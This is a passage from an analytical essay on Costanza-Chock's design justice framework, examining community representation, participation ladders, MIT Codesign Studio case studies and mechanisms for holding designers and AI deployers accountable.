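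It is easier to persuade companies to adopt the parts of design justice that cost them little. Costanza-Chock cites a McKinsey study of 366 firms, in which each 10 percent increase in the racial and ethnic diversity of US senior executives was associated with a 0.8 percent increase in earnings before interest and taxes. Costanza-Chock notes that such studies show at least a correlation, if not a cause. A manager could act on those figures by hiring more widely without letting communities make any decisions. In *Participatory AI*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Young makes the more ambitious business case that affected communities can direct companies towards real problems and so lead to better products. That argument may persuade a company to listen to a community, but it gives the company no reason to do what the community asks when that would be unprofitable.

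### Working around the company

In the Microsoft Research interview, Costanza-Chock gave another reason why diverse hiring is not enough: the industry belongs to an economic system that keeps using more resources on a finite planet. This is close to the view of Sloane and colleagues, but Costanza-Chock was not replying to them, and neither the book nor the interview contains a direct answer to the "oxymoron" charge.

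Costanza-Chock still sees room for employees to act. In HASTAC's *Collaborative Book Review* (2022), they said that some Design Justice Network members disagreed with the values of the firms they worked for and were looking for ways to apply at least some of the principles there. The Network was planning a zine on the subject. Costanza-Chock also praised Leila Sidi, a guitar maker who started TunaTone Instruments after looking at how the large manufacturers standardise their guitars. A small workshop can apply the prism idea literally by making instruments for players whom the standard sizes don't suit.

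Costanza-Chock also supports collective refusal and reports some successes besides the Google drone contract. The consulting firm McKinsey, for example, ended a $20 million contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Refusal can stop a project, but it doesn't change who owns the company. To change ownership, Costanza-Chock looks to platform cooperatives, which are online businesses owned by their workers. Examples include Stocksy, owned by its photographers, and Green Taxi in Denver, owned by its drivers.

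Cooperatives are the book's most direct answer to the commercial objection, since they have no outside shareholders to put first. But the examples are marketplaces and a music-streaming service, which need far less capital than a foundation model. A cooperative that rented a large company's model would own its app but still depend on that company's training decisions. It would also have to cover its costs, so it might neglect unprofitable users, as an ordinary firm might.

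A company can also adopt the vocabulary of justice without changing who makes decisions. Sloane and colleagues warn of this and compare it to the use of "ethical AI" as a smokescreen. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin expressed a deeper worry, that "design" itself can become a brand for justice and make old demands for liberation sound new. Costanza-Chock's definition of design is open to this criticism because it includes planning and problem-solving of all kinds. A tenants' meeting or a strike could qualify, and it is unclear what either would gain from the label. Costanza-Chock does reject stories in which designers save everyone else, and wants designers to play a part in wider social movements. That is a good answer to designers who exaggerate their own importance, but it doesn't prevent companies from using the language of design justice as marketing.

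By 2022, Costanza-Chock's own work relied more on outside pressure. They were then director of research and design at the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI. The League had studied bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to find faults in its systems. Twitter ran one after users noticed that its photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces over Black ones and the company's engineers confirmed the problem. Such programmes bring in knowledge the company lacks, but they usually begin after it has built the product.

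The League's campaign against ID.me was about whether to use a system at all. In early 2022 the US tax agency planned to require people to scan their faces with the company's software to see their tax records. The League and other organisations objected publicly and lobbied officials, and the agency dropped the face-recognition option. About 30 state agencies also had contracts with ID.me, and public records requests turned up around 700 reports from people who said they could not verify their identity, many of them while seeking unemployment benefits. The campaign achieved something a design workshop inside ID.me probably would not have, but the taxpayers it helped had not chosen any of these organisations to act for them.

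## Who speaks for a community, and what makes designers answer to it?

Few of the taxpayers in the ID.me case had reason to mind who acted for them. Representation is harder in most design projects, because people who share a neighbourhood or a disability often want different things. Critics say Costanza-Chock is vague about accountability to a community. This complaint covers four questions: who belongs to the community, who represents it, what it may decide, and what happens if the designers ignore it. Costanza-Chock is fairly clear about who represents the community and partly answers what it may decide, but offers much less on what happens when designers ignore it.

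### Finding the community

In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock treats what a community is, and how anyone can know what it wants, as questions for democratic theory and political philosophy. They think designers can criticise simple ideas of community without concluding that communities don't exist. They offer no test of membership, and instead assume that people who face a problem are already working on it. They therefore advise designers to join organisations doing that work, choosing ones that are led by marginalised people and have strong mechanisms for accountability to them.

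This is why the design justice team in Costanza-Chock's gentrification example would work under tenants' organisations. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Costanza-Chock cites, points out that workers may not speak freely in a design meeting when their managers are present. Tenants may be just as careful in front of a landlord. But the rule is hard to teach. One group of Costanza-Chock's MIT students could have worked closely with an organisation already fighting displacement, but wanted to include developers and landlords in the design process.

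Designers who choose to work under an organisation still face a problem if organisations disagree. Suppose a tenants' union wants to stop a new apartment block, while a disability group supports it because it will have lifts. Both speak for people who could lose their homes. In the HASTAC interview, Costanza-Chock said that groups in a coalition are unlikely to have completely aligned interests, and should find where their aims overlap and commit to shared goals. The two groups might well agree to campaign for repairs to existing buildings, but their aims for the new block do not overlap, so the designers would have to take a side.

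An organisation may also represent its own members badly. A tenants' association, for example, might hold every meeting in English when half the building speaks Spanish. For a design course at MIT, Costanza-Chock's teaching team looked for organisations with a record of good work in their communities. That is a sensible precaution, but a group can do good work for years without giving its members any way to remove its leaders. Many of the people a design affects also belong to no organisation.

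Research on recruitment suggests that designers' own contacts strongly influence who takes part. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects and interviewed five AI researchers. Researchers usually started recruitment themselves, most often through organisations, and tended to recruit people who would use the system or label its data. All five relied heavily on personal networks. One also often made cold calls to avoid hearing only from people with the same interests, but another described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a collaboration. A third left out an affected group because the ethics review and other obstacles could have added years to the study.

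Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, found their interviewees through their own networks, and that they interviewed no community groups. Their study is good evidence of what researchers find difficult, but it cannot show whether the communities thought the right people had spoken for them.

Designers might do better to search more widely for participants. Workshop participants in *Co-Producing AI* (2025) wanted teams to settle a project's area of impact, area of interest and constraints before deciding whom to approach. They discussed recruiting through open calls, labour unions and community organisations, provided that the project could pay people. An open call can reach someone who belongs to no group, although it favours people with time to answer.

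Even a broad set of organisations may not produce one community view. For a doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal over two years to collect preferences about images of public spaces, then used them to adjust an image-generating model. At a later workshop, residents compared the adjusted model's images with the original's. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, but were neutral 1,100 times, so more than half of the judgements gave designers no direction. Some residents may have found the images too similar, or been tired. Mushkani also thinks neutrality can reflect values that people hold in balance or dispute, and warns that residents outside the organisations' networks may be missing.

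### A theory from the United States

A designer who wants to choose organisations led by marginalised people needs a view of who is marginalised. Costanza-Chock takes theirs from Black feminist thought, including the matrix of domination, and anticipates the objection that this imposes a US understanding of race, class and gender on everyone else. They reply that although Black feminists developed these concepts, the systems the concepts describe, such as white supremacy, capitalism and settler colonialism, operate worldwide. Those systems work differently from place to place, so designers have to work out the details locally.

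The reply is half convincing. Researchers have used design justice in Sweden and Ukraine, so it is not confined to the United States. But Costanza-Chock assumes that much the same systems of power operate everywhere and vary only in their local form. In a town where caste determines who can use a well, a designer using a list of these systems drawn up for Detroit could miss the most important division. Collins allowed for other systems of power, so the theory can include caste. But the designer would still have to learn about it from people in the town, and would again have to choose whom to ask.

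### How much the community decides

Costanza-Chock uses the ladder of participation from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on US urban planning to describe how much say people have. On the bottom rungs, officials manage dissent. In the middle, they inform people or ask for opinions but make the decision themselves. At the top, residents share power or hold it.

Costanza-Chock turns the ladder into the vertical axis of a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the five phases of a design model from Stanford's design school: empathise, define, ideate, prototype and test. Each project is a line that rises and falls as the community gains or loses influence. A company might work closely with residents to define a problem, drop them while its engineers build a prototype, then bring them back to test it. The lines are hypothetical, but Costanza-Chock intends them to show that communities very rarely have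 control from start to finish, while acknowledging that real projects revisit their phases.

The diagram makes it harder for a team to present its best workshop as typical of the whole project. In the AMINA study, for example, the line would start low, because the researchers set the assistant's goals, and rise when organisers and donors sketched its features. But a single line treats the community as one participant, so it could sit near the top while one faction made every decision. The diagram also gives every phase the same width, although the power to reject a project at the start matters more than the power to choose its colours at the end. Somebody has to judge how high the line should go, so a team could learn a good deal by asking the designers and the residents to draw it separately.

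The ladder also helps assess another part of Costanza-Chock's reply to the complaint about design by committee, their argument that the quality of the result depends on how the committee decides. It might use consensus, a majority vote or a ranked ballot, or let one delegated person decide after listening to everyone. The community holds the power if it appoints that person and can replace them, but if the designer listens and decides, this is consultation, in the middle of Arnstein's ladder. Costanza-Chock's reply shows that shared decisions need not be slow or mediocre, but some of the quickest procedures are also the easiest for designers to control.

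### What happened in the Codesign Studio

Costanza-Chock tried these ideas out in the Codesign Studio, an MIT course in which students design projects with community organisations chosen by the teaching team. Each organisation typically sends one or two staff or active members to join the student team and attend the weekly class, and the course helps pay for them to take part. Over six years, teams repeatedly reported in their case studies that it was very hard to define the community and to make accountability to it work in practice.

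Costanza-Chock's main remedy is a written agreement. They told HASTAC that the agreement should state in plain language who attends meetings, who makes decisions, who will own and maintain the result, and how the partners will tell the project's story afterwards. Students receive a template they can change with their partner. A written agreement at least makes a group's structure visible. Costanza-Chock cites the feminist writer Jo Freeman, who argued that groups that claim to have no structure often hide who has power.

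ZUMIX, a youth arts organisation in the Boston area, built an internet radio with a student team. Their agreement gave decisions jointly to ZUMIX staff, a youth representative and the students, but nobody ever filled the youth seat. The team later blamed inexperience, a wish to get things done and "unrecognized ageism". The agreement did not prevent a dispute over the radio's case. The staff wanted to put the device inside an old wooden radio, to reflect the organisation's commitment to remixing and sustainability. The students wanted an acrylic case shaped like a giant Z and made one, and ZUMIX was unhappy with the result.

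The students' case study suggests that regular checks on how the team made decisions might have helped. A check could have exposed the empty seat, but to settle the argument over the radio's case, the agreement needed a rule for deadlocks. If the community is supposed to lead, the obvious rule is that ZUMIX has the final say on what its radio looks like.

Another partner did influence a more important decision. MIT students working with the Urban Youth Collaborative in New York considered a public social media campaign to document police abuse in high schools. The group's organisers warned that the pupils would have to face the same officers every day and might suffer retaliation. This is good evidence for involving people who know the setting, because the MIT students had overlooked a serious danger. It is weaker evidence of accountability, since a warning protects people only if the designers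 act on it.

In the Upham's Corner project in Boston, students built a device to collect residents' views on the future of urban planning for a week-long exhibit run with a local partner, DS4SI. DS4SI liked how the device looked, but it broke down and worked for only about half the week. A month after the project ended, DS4SI had received neither an analysis of the answers nor the raw data. Costanza-Chock uses the case to show that a handover can fail even with a written agreement, usually because the students have moved on rather than because they intend to break the agreement.

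A clause giving DS4SI ownership of the data would not have been enough, because DS4SI still wouldn't have had the files. The partner suggested requiring students to hand everything over before the semester ended and making their grades depend on it. This probably would have worked, since students care about grades and would still have been around at the deadline. But the teacher controls the grades, so the students would have been answering to MIT on the partner's behalf. Unlike a design firm's client, who can withhold the last payment, a community partner that isn't paying has nothing to withhold.

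The agreement could more simply have required each answer to be saved directly to an account that DS4SI controlled. DS4SI would then have had the raw data even if every student left the next day, although it would still have needed someone to analyse it. The agreement also needed to require a test before the exhibit and name someone to make repairs, because no clause about data could have recovered the answers lost while the device was broken.

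These are small projects, and the teams evaluated themselves. Still, Costanza-Chock had little to gain by publishing their own course's failures, which makes those accounts more credible than a list of successes would be. Handover problems also occur outside the classroom. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said non-profits were no longer using the tools the researchers had built for them. Sometimes the researchers had moved to other universities, and sometimes the non-profit had changed how it collected data. One interviewee said there was little funding to maintain such systems.

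### Checks on designers

Costanza-Chock also had evidence from practitioners. For *#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018), researchers and partner organisations interviewed 109 people who use technology for social justice or the public interest, and held 11 focus groups with 79 more. One of the report's five main recommendations was to adopt co-design and concrete mechanisms of accountability to communities. The researchers shared some decisions in a similar way, as the partner organisations helped to write the research questions and draw the conclusions.

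The 188 participants had varied backgrounds but mostly worked in the United States, and the researchers chose them because they were practitioners. They could explain what made accountability difficult and what they would accept, but they were not well placed to judge whether the people they served could make them change course. A tenant who had complained about an app and heard nothing back would be better able to judge that.

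In the book, Costanza-Chock proposes evaluating any design with the three questions behind the Detroit workshop's circles: who took part, who benefited and who was harmed. They also want more firms to offer intersectional audits, and designers to press professional and standards bodies to adopt guidelines. Costanza-Chock cites research by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who found that companies improved their products after public audits exposed bias in them. US disability law goes further by making some accessibility standards compulsory, but the design historian Aimi Hamraie found that designers mostly treat accessibility as a checklist to complete at the end, and as a burden imposed by the legal department.

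Costanza-Chock calls such laws real victories but not a cure, and does not want to impose one set of criteria on everyone. Allowing different criteria respects differences between communities, but makes it hard for a designer to fail, because a firm can pick the form of evaluation it expects to pass. In public audits and under disability law, outsiders apply the test, and a bad result damages the firm's reputation or puts it at legal risk. Both put pressure on designers, but neither requires the affected community to lead.

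In *Just Design*, the design scholar Parvin (2023) doubts that shifting power to communities would be enough. Parvin regards inclusive methods as necessary but thinks designers must also treat their work as ethical inquiry. For example, engineers working on self-driving cars often ask which ethical theory should determine whom the car hits when a crash is unavoidable. Parvin would have them ask how cars came to dominate cities, what other kinds of transport self-driving cars might rule out, and what it would be like to live where an algorithm could select you as a target. Different theories of justice then help designers see the situation in several ways. Parvin thinks codes and standards do little to encourage such inquiry because they turn into mindless checklists.

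One of Parvin's warnings about participatory design applies directly to the Design Justice Network's principle that designers should be facilitators. A designer who claims only to have carried out the community's wishes can avoid responsibility for how the team defined the problem and what it built. Suppose a residents' association asks for a camera system that alerts members whenever a homeless person enters the courtyard. A designer acting only as a facilitator would build it. Costanza-Chock's questions about harm give the designer grounds to object, since homeless people are affected too, but the designer would then be overruling the organisation that was meant to lead. Better ethical training would help a designer notice this conflict in the framework, but it wouldn't make the choice any less uncomfortable.

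*Resistance Technologies* (2025) makes a similar complaint about several design frameworks, including design justice. It says they help engineers who already care about social problems see how and why to design, but often give too little guidance on what to build. Parvin's inquiry might help a team make a better choice about what to build, but it would not give residents any power over a team that inquired carefully and then did as it liked.

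Mushkani's thesis deals more directly with that power. Mushkani argues that people should be able to contest, revise and shut down AI systems that materially shape their lives, and sets out what a city would have to do to allow this. The city's contracts would list permitted and forbidden uses and give auditors access. The city would also record who has authority to decide at each stage, and budget for participation. A resident who objected could file a complaint and seek an independent review, which might lead the city to pause, change or retire the system.

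The proposal also covers communities that disagree. A city would keep a public "value register" showing which standards residents broadly accept and which they still dispute, and a "disagreement log" of who differed, why, and how this affected the decision. In the apartment-block example, these records would make it harder for anyone to present the block, or its cancellation, as what the community wanted, but officials would still have to decide whether to side with the tenants' union or the disability group.

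Of these proposals, Mushkani's comes closest to specifying what should happen when designers ignore people. It depends on the city being the customer, because a buyer can refuse or end a contract. Residents have no such power over a company that sells directly to the public. The city may also ignore residents itself, and it will not always welcome a review of its decisions. Mushkani leaves each city to specify who has the authority to pause or end a system, the detail officials have most reason to leave vague.
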